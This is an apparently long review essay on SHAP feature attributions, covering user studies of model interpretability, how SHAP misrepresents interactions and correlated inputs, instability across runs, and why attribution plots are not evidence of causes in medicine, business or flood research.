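The largest of the experiments discussed here tested readable models and didn't involve SHAP. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear regression. The model used either two inputs, number of bathrooms and floor area, or all eight shown on screen. Only some participants could see its coefficients. The two models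 made the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, while people who could see all eight coefficients of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Participants were less accurate than the model, so they would have done better by copying it. But people who could see the two-input model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did.

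The team used unusual apartments to test how well people detected the model's errors. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for the low number of bedrooms, so it overpriced the apartment. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

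Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

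These results count against the idea that a model helps its users simply because they can read it. Even eight coefficients were too many for this audience, and a regression on the chemotherapy study's nine inputs would have more. But the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, and the finding about errors rests largely on one invented apartment. Rudin's argument also concerns a different task, in which analysts look for faults before anyone uses the model. Nobody in the experiments saw a SHAP plot, so the results aren't evidence for choosing SHAP over readable models.

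### SHAP in front of readers

The most direct evidence here on SHAP itself comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Feedzai, which builds fraud detection systems. They had 37 people review cases from five datasets and decide whether each case was a risk, which produced 3,735 reviews. The datasets covered maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and payment fraud. Five of the 37 people were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew about Shapley values.

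Each reviewer saw a risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted tree ensemble, with either no explanation or a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The team compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differed in the value function, which is the rule for filling in missing inputs. Everything else on the screen stayed the same.

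None of the eight versions reliably made reviewers more accurate than they were with no explanation. The odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no difference. These estimates are rough because so few people took part. For the best version, the data are consistent with any ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the true effect could be anything from a small harm to a moderate benefit.

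Confidence did rise with some versions. The one that follows Lundberg and Lee's SHAP definition raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%. A version close to their shortcut, which ignores the known values, raised the odds by only 11%, which could be due to chance. The team warns that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. This warning seems justified for some versions, depending on the value function, which applied papers seldom discuss.

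Reviewers also did not give higher clarity ratings to explanations that scored well on the usual mathematical tests. The version people most often rated as clear fills in each missing input independently, even if this creates impossible combinations. It is one of the least realistic of the eight versions, and it did not reliably raise accuracy.

For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted a different audience, about 30 legal experts on European data protection law. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Participants imagined being legal advisers to a bank that had rejected a loan application based on the output of a random forest. Everyone saw a global SHAP plot, which ranks inputs across all customers. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision, and eight of the nine saw a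 SHAP plot for the customer.

Participants generally found the global plot unclear, and they didn't think a customer could use it to contest the decision. One complained that it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Most said the individual plot helped them understand the decision to some degree, although they still had questions. Participants were evenly divided on whether the individual plot would let a customer contest the decision, and most thought it inadequate for checking that the decision was lawful and fair.

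With only nine participants, the study by State and colleagues can reveal problems but not how common they are. State and colleagues asked the experts for opinions and did not test whether they could predict the model's output or spot its mistakes. In one of the two cases, the model had wrongly classed the customer as high risk, but this made little difference to what participants wrote. They may have been judging the form of the explanation, which the questions encouraged.

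One of the lawyers thought that ordinary customers would find plain text easier than a plot. Several teams now use language models to write such text, and Lukassen and colleagues tested whether it helps. They trained XGBoost to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turn the SHAP values for 60 weeks into prose. The readers were the same two models, so the results are not evidence about people, but they are still useful as a trial run of the tests.

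Over 2,730 judgments, the prose did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. In the first task, readers classified the size of the forecast's error. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. But this task may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. Just under half of the forecasts fell into a single category, so a reader who always chose that category would have scored 48%.

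The team's most worrying result came from replacing recent electricity use with values that made no sense for the season, then asking readers whether the forecast was reliable. Readers recognised 30% of the bad forecasts as unreliable without the prose, but only 15% with it. The prose accurately reported the SHAP values for the corrupted inputs, which made a bad forecast sound reasonable. A doctor could face the same problem with a mistyped blood count, because SHAP would still divide the resulting prediction among the inputs. An experiment with doctors would be needed to find out whether they would also be reassured.

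### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments have had better results. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies using snow in the background, then used it to test LIME on 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested snow as a cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped the students spot the fault, although the students had technical training and the flaw was easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow.

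In a 2018 study, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues gave anaesthetists a system that predicted dangerous falls in blood oxygen during surgery and used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to show the contributing factors. They estimated that anaesthetists who anticipated 15% of these events unaided could anticipate 30% with the system. But the doctors received the risk estimate and the explanation together, so some or all of the gain could have come from the prediction.

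By contrast, Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone. Jesus and colleagues ran that experiment, and some of them also worked on the 2026 audit. Across these experiments, attributions look most promising when trained people search for a fault in a model, and least promising when people use them to decide individual cases. That pattern is tentative because the experiments also differ in methods, readers and tasks.

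None of these studies compared a SHAP plot for a black box with a readable model that predicted about as well, using the same readers. The chemotherapy model would be a good subject because Ding and colleagues already know the outcomes of 296 test patients. One group of oncologists could see patients' records with the model's predictions, a second could also see the SHAP plots, and a third could use a short points score instead. Each group would need some cases with a deliberate error, such as a white cell count with the decimal point in the wrong place. The researchers could then compare how often the doctors caught the errors and how well they judged which patients were in danger.

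## Whether SHAP shows how a model works

A doctor could understand every number in a waterfall plot and still misunderstand the model if the numbers describe it badly. An explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it describes what a model does. How faithful SHAP is depends on the model. For linear and additive models, it is provably exact. When inputs interact, models that behave very differently can have the same SHAP values.

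### Models that SHAP describes correctly

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs are independent. While the value of input i is unknown, the expected prediction contains wᵢ times that input's mean, mᵢ. When the value xᵢ becomes known, wᵢxᵢ takes its place and nothing else in the sum changes. The expected prediction therefore moves by

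φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

whichever other inputs were already known. Since every order of revealing the inputs gives the same move, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. If a model adds half a percentage point of risk per year of age and the mean age is 60, a 70-year-old gets +5 for age. A doctor who knows the mean can divide 5 by 10 and get the coefficient back.

The argument barely changes for an additive model, where a function fᵢ of any shape replaces each wᵢxᵢ. The SHAP value becomes

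φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − mean of fᵢ

and a dependence plot redraws the model's own curve for that input, shifted up or down so that its average is zero. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this as part of a more general result. They also trained an additive model on a dataset about travel and ran the standard SHAP software on it. For the input they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

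This shows that SHAP values have a real connection to the model. But the guarantee covers additive models, which people can read without SHAP.

### How interactions disappear into the numbers

For a patient with both risk factors, the clinic's decision tree predicts a risk of 60%, with SHAP values of +17.5 for smoking and +12.5 for blood pressure. Compare it with the additive model

risk = 35S + 25H

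where S is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and H works the same way for high blood pressure. This model also predicts 60% for the patient. Half of all patients smoke, so smoking's SHAP value is 35 × (1 − ½) = +17.5, and by the same sum blood pressure gets +12.5. The two waterfall plots are identical. But if the patient did not smoke, the additive model's prediction would fall by 35 points, to 25%, and the tree's would fall by 40, to 20%. The absurd model that predicts 0% for non-smokers with high blood pressure also has the same plot, and its prediction would fall by 60.

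SHAP can also get the direction wrong, if a reader takes a positive value to mean that removing the input would lower the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a side effect from two drugs, A and B. The risk is 0% with neither drug, 60% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 40% with both, perhaps because the drugs partly counteract each other. Half of all patients take A, half take B, and the two are independent, so the average prediction is 37.5%. For a patient who takes both, learning about A before B raises the expected risk from 37.5% to 50%. Learning about A after B lowers it from 45% to 40%. So

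φ(A) = ½ (50 − 37.5) + ½ (40 − 45) = 6.25 − 2.5 = +3.75

A waterfall plot would show drug A raising this patient's risk. Yet without drug A the model would predict 50% instead of 40%.

Bordt and von Luxburg trace the missing information to how SHAP handles interactions. They write any model as the sum of an average, a separate effect for each input, and a term for each interaction. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the patient on both drugs, A's separate effect is +12.5, B's is +7.5, and the interaction is −17.5. Each drug gets half of the interaction (−8.75), so A's SHAP value is +3.75 and B's is −1.25. Nobody could tell from those two values alone that the interaction is the largest term. An input can even have a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel out.

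Bordt and von Luxburg also point out that SHAP does not describe how the model behaves close to the case at hand, although this is a common belief. The calculation combines some of the patient's values with values from other people, and the results can be very unlike the patient.

### Correlated inputs and the choice of value function

Inputs in medical records are often correlated, and then SHAP values also depend on the value function. Researchers call Lundberg and Lee's original definition conditional because it fills in missing inputs with values typical of people who share the known ones. They call Lundberg and Lee's shortcut marginal because it ignores the known values when filling in the missing ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists the value function proposed for each of a range of SHAP methods and the one the method actually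 estimates. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, computes a marginal version.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the choice can matter with an example in which one input is a copy of another. For instance, a hospital might record smoking twice, at registration and again when a nurse sees the patient, with the two entries always agreeing. A model uses only the registration entry and outputs 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. Half of the patients smoke, so the average output is ½, and a smoker's output is ½ above it. SHAP divides this difference between the inputs.

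With the marginal rule, the nurse's entry gets no credit. Knowing it leaves the expected output at ½, because the software still draws the registration entry at random from all patients. With the conditional rule, either entry reveals that the patient smokes, so whichever comes first gets credit for the whole gap. Each entry gets ¼ on average, so half of the credit goes to the nurse's entry, which the model never uses.

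Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal rule. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. A person can change one field on the form and leave the rest alone, even if the underlying facts always occur together. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was the right definition, and researchers who improve the conditional estimate make SHAP worse.

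Their argument is persuasive if the question is how the software works. But the marginal rule tests the model on patients who don't exist, such as one recorded as a smoker at registration and a non-smoker by the nurse. A model that used only the nurse's entry would agree with the original on every real patient, yet the credit would move from the registration entry to the nurse's. Günther and colleagues prove a related result for simple step-shaped models of two inputs that are always equal. Marginal SHAP values are uninformative for these models, because someone could alter them by changing the model's output for impossible cases, without changing any real prediction.

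TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, has two settings. According to SHAP's documentation, it uses the marginal rule, labeled "interventional", if the user supplies a background dataset, and a "path-dependent" rule otherwise. When a tree splits on an unknown input, the path-dependent rule follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) finds that this rule is meant to approximate the conditional one but matches neither the conditional nor the marginal rule exactly. Its results depend on the trees' structure as well as their predictions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves this with two trees that make identical predictions but have different path-dependent SHAP values.

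The clinic's tree shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that smoking and high blood pressure are correlated. 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% only smoke, and 10% only have high blood pressure. The average prediction rises to 33%, which leaves 27 points to divide for a patient with both.

| Rule | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional | 14.5 | 12.5 |
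| Path-dependent, tree asks about smoking first | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about blood pressure first | 10 | 17 |

If the two risk factors were independent, all four rows would show 17.5 and 12.5. The trees in the two path-dependent rows make the same prediction for every possible patient, yet smoking appears three times as important as blood pressure in one and less important than blood pressure in the other. Leblanc also quotes a warning that an input with no influence on the predictions can get a nonzero TreeSHAP value.

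*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that TreeSHAP's two settings give different results whenever inputs are correlated. Two teams could therefore run the same software on the same XGBoost model and publish different rankings. Authors who write only that they used SHAP have not told readers enough to reproduce the numbers.

### What the theorems rule out

The drug example is one invented model, so it doesn't show how general the problem is. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study whether someone can use an input's attribution for one case to work out what the model would do if that input changed slightly. For example, a person refused a loan might ask whether a higher credit score would help.

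Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, in an additive model, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function. The theorem also requires two assumptions.

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the comparison data lie outside the small interval that the person is asking about.
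- The class of possible models is flexible enough to contain one with the behaviour in question inside the interval and a piecewise-linear shape outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In symbols, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Suppose a rule for deciding from SHAP values whether a model responds to an input is certain to identify at least 80% of the models that do. Then it can't be certain to rule out more than 20% of the models that don't, which is the rate you would get by guessing "responds" at random 80% of the time.

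A SHAP value doesn't show whether a model's prediction would rise or fall if an input changed. In a model with one input, completeness requires the SHAP value to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If a 70-year-old's predicted risk is ten points above average, age gets +10, whether the risk curve at 70 is rising, falling or flat. The proof for models with more inputs is similar. It keeps the model's behaviour the same inside a given interval and changes the model outside it to give the input any chosen SHAP value.

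This guarantee concerns the worst case, and SHAP might do better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. In one family of curves too simple for the main theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the prediction changed. In almost all experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the input. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but they also failed in many cases.

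None of these experiments used tree ensembles. The theorem doesn't directly cover them either, because a tree's predictions change in steps rather than along sloping lines. So Bilodeau and colleagues haven't measured how often SHAP misleads people about a model like the one for chemotherapy.

Their practical advice applies to any model, however. Someone who wants to know what a model would do with a different input can change the input and run the model again. Finding every input to which an unknown model is sensitive may take many runs. In an example with ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the sensitive models without a false alarm. But a doctor with one specific question, such as what the prediction would be if this patient did not smoke, needs only one run.

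The theorem of Günther and colleagues does cover trees, but SHAP passes their test of informativeness only if the tree's depth is limited. This is because, apart from the overall average, a patient's SHAP values depend only on predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with that patient. A deep enough tree can isolate those cases in tiny leaves and predict anything elsewhere. SHAP fails the test even for additive models if their curves can have unlimited detail. The formula for additive models still holds, but if a curve can jump anywhere, knowing one point on it doesn't help predict the next.

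The chemotherapy model has limited depth, so the theorem's guarantee technically applies to it. However, its 200 trees, each four questions deep, are equivalent to a single tree up to 800 questions deep. The proof relies on checking more cases than the tree has possible predictions, and a tree that deep could have 2⁸⁰⁰ possible predictions. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a doctor with a few hundred patients. Günther and colleagues also stress that an informative explanation may still be useless in practice, and that an uninformative one can serve as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging code.

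*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when just one group of inputs is correlated, and proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. This would settle the case of the duplicated smoking entry, because the two entries together get ½ under either rule.

### When the same model gets different explanations

For most kinds of model, SHAP software estimates the values from random samples, so they can differ from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that confidently classed a loan applicant as a bad risk. In one run, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run on the same network and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

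The team tested five kinds of model on four datasets and ran the explanation software five times on each case, usually with 100 background cases to fill in missing inputs. The worst result they single out came from a neural network for a dataset of 45,000 credit records. The top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same case. A more advanced sampling method lowered this to 32.0%. Explanations of the same kind of network were much steadier on two smaller datasets, where the usual top input ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

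Replacing the background data with a few cluster averages made the explanations far more repeatable, but not necessarily closer to the full-data values. For a decision tree on the credit records, the top three inputs differed noticeably from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. So repeatability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

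This kind of variation need not affect papers that use TreeSHAP, which calculates exact values for its chosen rule. With the same trees and the same background data (or none), it gives the same answer every time. However, Hwang and colleagues found that on the smaller datasets, retraining the model with a different random seed generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explanation software did. One of those datasets had 988 cases, almost exactly the size of the chemotherapy study. Ding and colleagues' ranking of nine inputs could therefore be partly due to chance in one training run, but only retraining their model would show whether it is.

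Other results are more reassuring about rankings. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical inputs into ranges before training left accuracy unchanged but shifted SHAP values by up to 59 times the software's sampling noise. The same three inputs still ranked highest throughout. Hwang and colleagues found almost the opposite, with small changes in size and large changes in rank. The two findings are compatible because whether a shift changes the ranking depends on how far apart the inputs' SHAP values are. A ranking is therefore more informative when a paper also reports those gaps.

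People who want to hide how a model works can also manipulate its explanations on purpose.

### Three replies from SHAP's defenders

Defenders of SHAP can fairly answer that careful analysts don't rely on a single SHAP value. In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar admits that interactions make SHAP values "a bit tricky" to interpret, but says they are well connected to what the model does. He is confident of this partly because of plots that combine SHAP values for many cases.

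Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give this reply some mathematical support. They call a patient's SHAP values locally stable if, within some region around the patient, each one changes by no more than a tolerance set for that input. Since SHAP values add up to the prediction, the tolerances also limit how much the prediction can change in that region. With nine inputs and a tolerance of 0.05 for each, it can change by at most 0.45. The paper proves that SHAP values become informative when they come with such a region and small enough tolerances. In one of its examples, age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old in a model of heart disease, and most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. A doctor learns more from seeing all of these values than from seeing only the −0.22.

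Even when SHAP values are stable, a dependence plot may not show how the prediction would change if one input changed. In another example from the same paper, the SHAP values for age rise steadily across similar patients, but when the team increased one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. This can happen because the plot shows only the SHAP values for age, and those of other inputs can change with age too.

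The clinic's tree is a small example of the same effect. When the two risk factors are independent, smoking's SHAP value among patients with high blood pressure is −17.5 for non-smokers and +17.5 for smokers, a difference of 35, but the predicted risks differ by 40. The other five points are in the SHAP value of blood pressure, which rises from +7.5 for non-smokers to +12.5 for smokers. The plot for the two drugs is misleading as well as incomplete. Drug A's SHAP value is positive for every patient who takes it and negative for every patient who doesn't, so A appears to always raise the risk, but it lowers the risk by ten points for patients who take drug B.

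Interactions spread the dots in a dependence plot vertically, so vertical spread is a warning sign. Günther and colleagues show that if, for every input, patients in a region who share the same value also have nearly the same SHAP value, then an additive model approximates the black box in that region. The typical error is at most the number of inputs times the typical spread. With nine inputs and a typical spread of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.09. The plots can therefore be trustworthy for one group of similar patients even if the model as a whole is far from additive.

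A second reply is to report interactions separately. SHAP's software for tree models can return a table for each patient, with the inputs' separate effects on the diagonal and the interactions between pairs elsewhere. The shapiq package also computes interactions for XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests. For the patient who smokes and has high blood pressure, these values distinguish all three models that have the same waterfall plot.

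| Model | Smoking alone | Blood pressure alone | Interaction | Fall in risk without smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's tree | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 35S + 25H | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 35 |
| Absurd model | 5 | 0 | 25 | 60 |

In this small example, interaction values solve the problem completely. A doctor could even calculate the last column from the others. Because half of all patients smoke and the inputs are independent, the fall is twice the sum of smoking's separate effect and the interaction.

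A complete explanation of a larger model needs many more numbers. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that an explanation using the marginal rule recovers a model if it includes interactions among as many inputs as the model combines. A tree in the chemotherapy model can combine four of the nine inputs, so a complete explanation might need a term for every group of up to four, or 255 numbers per patient. Stopping at pairs would cut this to 45, with no guarantee that the omitted interactions are small. Interactions can also be hard to estimate. When Bordt and von Luxburg tested a function built from a single seven-way interaction, they could detect the interaction reliably but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. Too few samples also produced simpler effects that weren't in the function.

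Molnar's third reply is that different methods usually agree. He compares the overall picture from SHAP with those from its rivals, and also compares two kinds of effect plot, one of which is known to have trouble with correlated inputs. He reports that in most of his cases the two plots looked much alike even when inputs were correlated. This agreement is reassuring about broad patterns, such as whether risk tends to rise with age. It is weaker evidence about one patient, because methods that average over many people can all miss the same interaction. For a single patient, the best second method is to change the input and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

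### When a model has earned the word "explainable"

Given these results, authors can make different claims from the same SHAP plot. The weakest is that an input accounts for a certain share of the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. This claim follows from the definition of SHAP values, but readers need to know the value function and the background data to interpret the share. If the software relies on sampling, authors also need to show that the values stay similar when it is run again. If they claim that one input matters more than another, that order should also hold when the model is retrained.

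Researchers need more evidence to claim that a plot shows how the model responds to an input. They would have to show that the model is close to additive among the patients concerned, report the interactions, or change the input and compare the new predictions with the plot. If they do any of these, they have explained part of the model's behaviour, and "explainable" seems a reasonable word for the result. Without such a check, they have only calculated SHAP values for a black box, and "explainable" overstates what they have shown.

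Ding and colleagues make claims of both kinds. They rank white cell count first, which is a claim about shares. They also report that predicted risk rises sharply once the count falls below a certain level, which most doctors would take as a claim about how the model responds. Anyone with the model and the data for the 296 test patients could check this second claim in an afternoon by lowering each patient's count in steps while keeping the other eight inputs fixed. If nearly all of the predictions rise at about the same point, the dependence plot has explained how the model uses white cell count. If some rise and others fall, the plot has averaged over an interaction that doctors would need to know about.

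## Whether SHAP results can be read as findings about the world

Suppose Ding and colleagues ran that check and found that nearly every prediction rose once the white cell count fell below about the same level. That would be a fact about their model of 200 trees. A doctor might take the same plot as evidence that patients with low counts suffer dangerous falls more often, which is an association in the data, or that raising the count before the next cycle would protect them, which is a question of cause and effect. The doctor can't tell from the word "interpretable" in a title which of these three the paper studied.

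### A useful predictor that causes nothing

SHAP's own documentation warns against reading causes into its plots, and Scott Lundberg, a co-inventor of the method, helped write the warning. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew exactly what made people renew. They trained XGBoost on eight inputs, including the discount offered to each customer and the number of bugs the customer reported, and then ran SHAP.

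In the simulation, the model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. This pattern is useful to a finance department forecasting revenue, because these customers do renew more often. But reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly lowers the chance. The link comes from how much a customer needs the product, which is not one of the model's inputs. Customers who need the product more use it more, so they encounter more bugs. They are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew.

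In the simulation, a bigger discount makes a customer slightly more likely to renew, but SHAP gives discounts the opposite sign because the sales team offers the biggest ones to customers who need the product least. In the published code, a customer whose need is one unit above zero gets an average discount of 19%, and one whose need is one unit below zero gets 31%. The extra discount adds about 0.04 to the log-odds of renewal, while the lower need directly subtracts 2.52. A model given only the discount will therefore associate large discounts with lost customers, and SHAP will report that association correctly.

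Advertising has no effect on renewal either, but the company spends more on active users and on those with a recent upgrade, and both groups tend to renew. XGBoost can use ad spend as a summary of the two. Discount, ad spend and bug reports ranked highest in the SHAP bar chart, so a manager who read the chart as a list of things to change would have been misled about all three. The model did capture the real effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other inputs and to any unmeasured factor.

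### From the model to the data

Dillon and colleagues are mostly concerned with inferring causes from associations. Inferring facts about the data from the model can also go wrong, and researchers often do it. A 2024 review of 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME found that 77 of them (about 42.5%) read the explanations as evidence about the data.

Business researchers usually want an input's marginal effect, meaning how the outcome changes with that input when the others stay the same. To test whether explanations supply this, the reviewers simulated data with known effects. They checked whether the explanations correctly showed an input raising or lowering the outcome (direction alignment) and how strong the inputs' effects were (strength alignment). They concluded that good alignment requires high predictive accuracy, but that accuracy alone is not enough, and that correlated inputs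 are the main source of error.

A small calculation shows how an accurate model can be wrong about the data. Suppose a retailer wants to predict customers' spending from income (I) and home value (H), each measured in standard deviations from its average. The true relationship is

spending = 3I − H

perhaps because people with expensive homes have larger mortgages. A rival model predicts I + H instead. It gets the direction of home value wrong, and it treats the two inputs as equally strong when income matters three times as much.

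The rival's error for any customer is 2(I − H), which is small whenever income and home value are close together. If ρ is the correlation between them, the average squared error is 8(1 − ρ) and the variance of spending is 10 − 6ρ. The share of the variation in spending that the rival explains is therefore

1 − 8(1 − ρ) / (10 − 6ρ)

| Correlation between income and home value | Variation the wrong model explains |
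|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 98% |

When the inputs are independent, the rival model's poor accuracy shows that it is wrong. At a correlation of 0.99, it is almost as accurate as the true model, and noise in real data could easily hide the remaining 2%. Marginal SHAP values would describe the rival model perfectly, and its dependence plot for home value would slope steadily upwards. It would be a mistake to read that slope as a fact about customers.

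The reviewers suggest checking whether equally accurate models agree, and treating disagreement as a warning. An analyst who trained both of the retailer's models, which would belong to the same Rashomon set, would see home value push predictions in opposite directions and know that the data couldn't show which direction was right. Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Any accurate model of Dillon's customers would probably connect bug reports with renewals, because the association is real. Several runs of XGBoost could also all rely heavily on ad spend, since the algorithm tends to select inputs that summarise others.

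### Bilirubin and floods

Machine learning researchers have warned for years against reading explanations such as SHAP results as findings about the world. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists unjustified causal interpretation as a pitfall, along with poor generalisation, dependent inputs and interactions. Researchers in medicine and the earth sciences now give similar warnings.

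In *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) review models that predict liver failure after surgeons remove part of a cancerous liver. They caution that SHAP values don't establish that changing an input would change the patient's risk. For example, in an XGBoost model that Tang and colleagues developed on 312 patients, SHAP ranked total bilirubin first, followed by the MELD score, a measure of liver disease, and a test of how fast the liver clears a dye. This ranking doesn't establish that lowering a patient's bilirubin would lower the risk of liver failure.

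Bilirubin is a waste product that a healthy liver removes from the blood. A high level before surgery is a good reason to worry about the patient, but it is largely a sign that the liver is working poorly, so a treatment that only lowered bilirubin might not reduce the risk. The outcome is also partly defined by bilirubin. Under the standard definition, a patient has liver failure if bilirubin and a clotting measure are both raised on or after the fifth day following surgery, so we should expect bilirubin before surgery to help predict it.

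Another problem with the ranking is that the MELD score includes bilirubin. Zhang and colleagues warn that explanations can be unstable when a measurement enters a model both alone and inside a composite score. The top bar alone therefore doesn't show how much bilirubin matters to Tang's model.

The earth sciences case is about winter floods in 134 British river catchments between 1969 and 2021. In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) trained random forests to estimate the size of each flood. They added inputs in stages, starting with latitude and longitude, then weather patterns, then catchment features, temperature and rainfall.

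A type of low-pressure system was the most common weather pattern on flood days, occurring on 19% of them, but adding weather patterns generally did not improve the estimates. Latitude and longitude alone explained 66% of the variation in flood size across the country, and the fullest set of inputs explained 84%. In most areas, the largest gains came from local weather and recent rainfall.

Every case in the data was already a flood, so the models estimated how big a flood would be, not whether one would happen. A weather pattern could cause many floods and still be of little use in predicting their size, so the results don't rule out low-pressure systems as a cause of floods. To tell from the 19% whether the pattern raises the chance of a flood, one would also need to know how common it is on other winter days. Ford and colleagues suggest that the patterns cover too large an area to capture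 what happens in one catchment.

The opposite mistake is to treat a useful predictor as a cause. Latitude helped the early models, but it does not itself affect floods. It stands in for differences in climate and landscape, so the team dropped it from the final models. SHAP then ranked aridity, a long-term measure of how dry a catchment is, first in the national model, ahead of rainfall on the day. In central and eastern England, where the final model explained only 33% of the variation, fixed features of the catchment such as its area ranked higher. The team plausibly attributes this to groundwater, but a ranking from such a weak model is poor evidence about what drives floods there.

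Emma Ford, who led the study, describes the same difficulty in a European Geosciences Union blog post, *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*. She had hoped feature importance would show which flood drivers mattered most, but found that the top inputs could change when she added predictors, changed the spatial scale or used another interpretation method. She now regards the results as insights into model behaviour, "not a definitive ranking of real world flood drivers".

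### SHAP as a source of hypotheses

SHAP can still be useful to scientists. A plot can suggest an idea that nobody had thought to test, and an idea doesn't need strong evidence to be worth testing. The reviewers of the business papers consider suggesting such ideas the most important legitimate use of explanations in research. In *How Interpretable Machine Learning Can Benefit Process Understanding in the Geosciences*, Jiang, Sweet and colleagues (2024) similarly list generating hypotheses about possible mechanisms among the practical uses of interpretable machine learning, but they also warn of common pitfalls that lead to false conclusions.

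Komatsu gives the fullest defence of reading SHAP results as findings in medicine. He argues that researchers should judge predictive machine learning by its accuracy on new cases, and exploratory machine learning by whether its patterns are stable and make biological sense. He points out that doctors first recognised Kawasaki disease from a few cases, before anyone had a hypothesis to test. He also recommends putting confidence intervals on the rankings of inputs and comparing several kinds of model, since random forests and XGBoost can rank the same inputs differently.

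Komatsu wants researchers to validate such findings on independent datasets. This is a good way to check whether a pattern arose by chance, but it is a poor test of causation. If Dillon and colleagues simulated another 10,000 customers, bug reports would predict renewals again, because customers' need for the product would still drive both.

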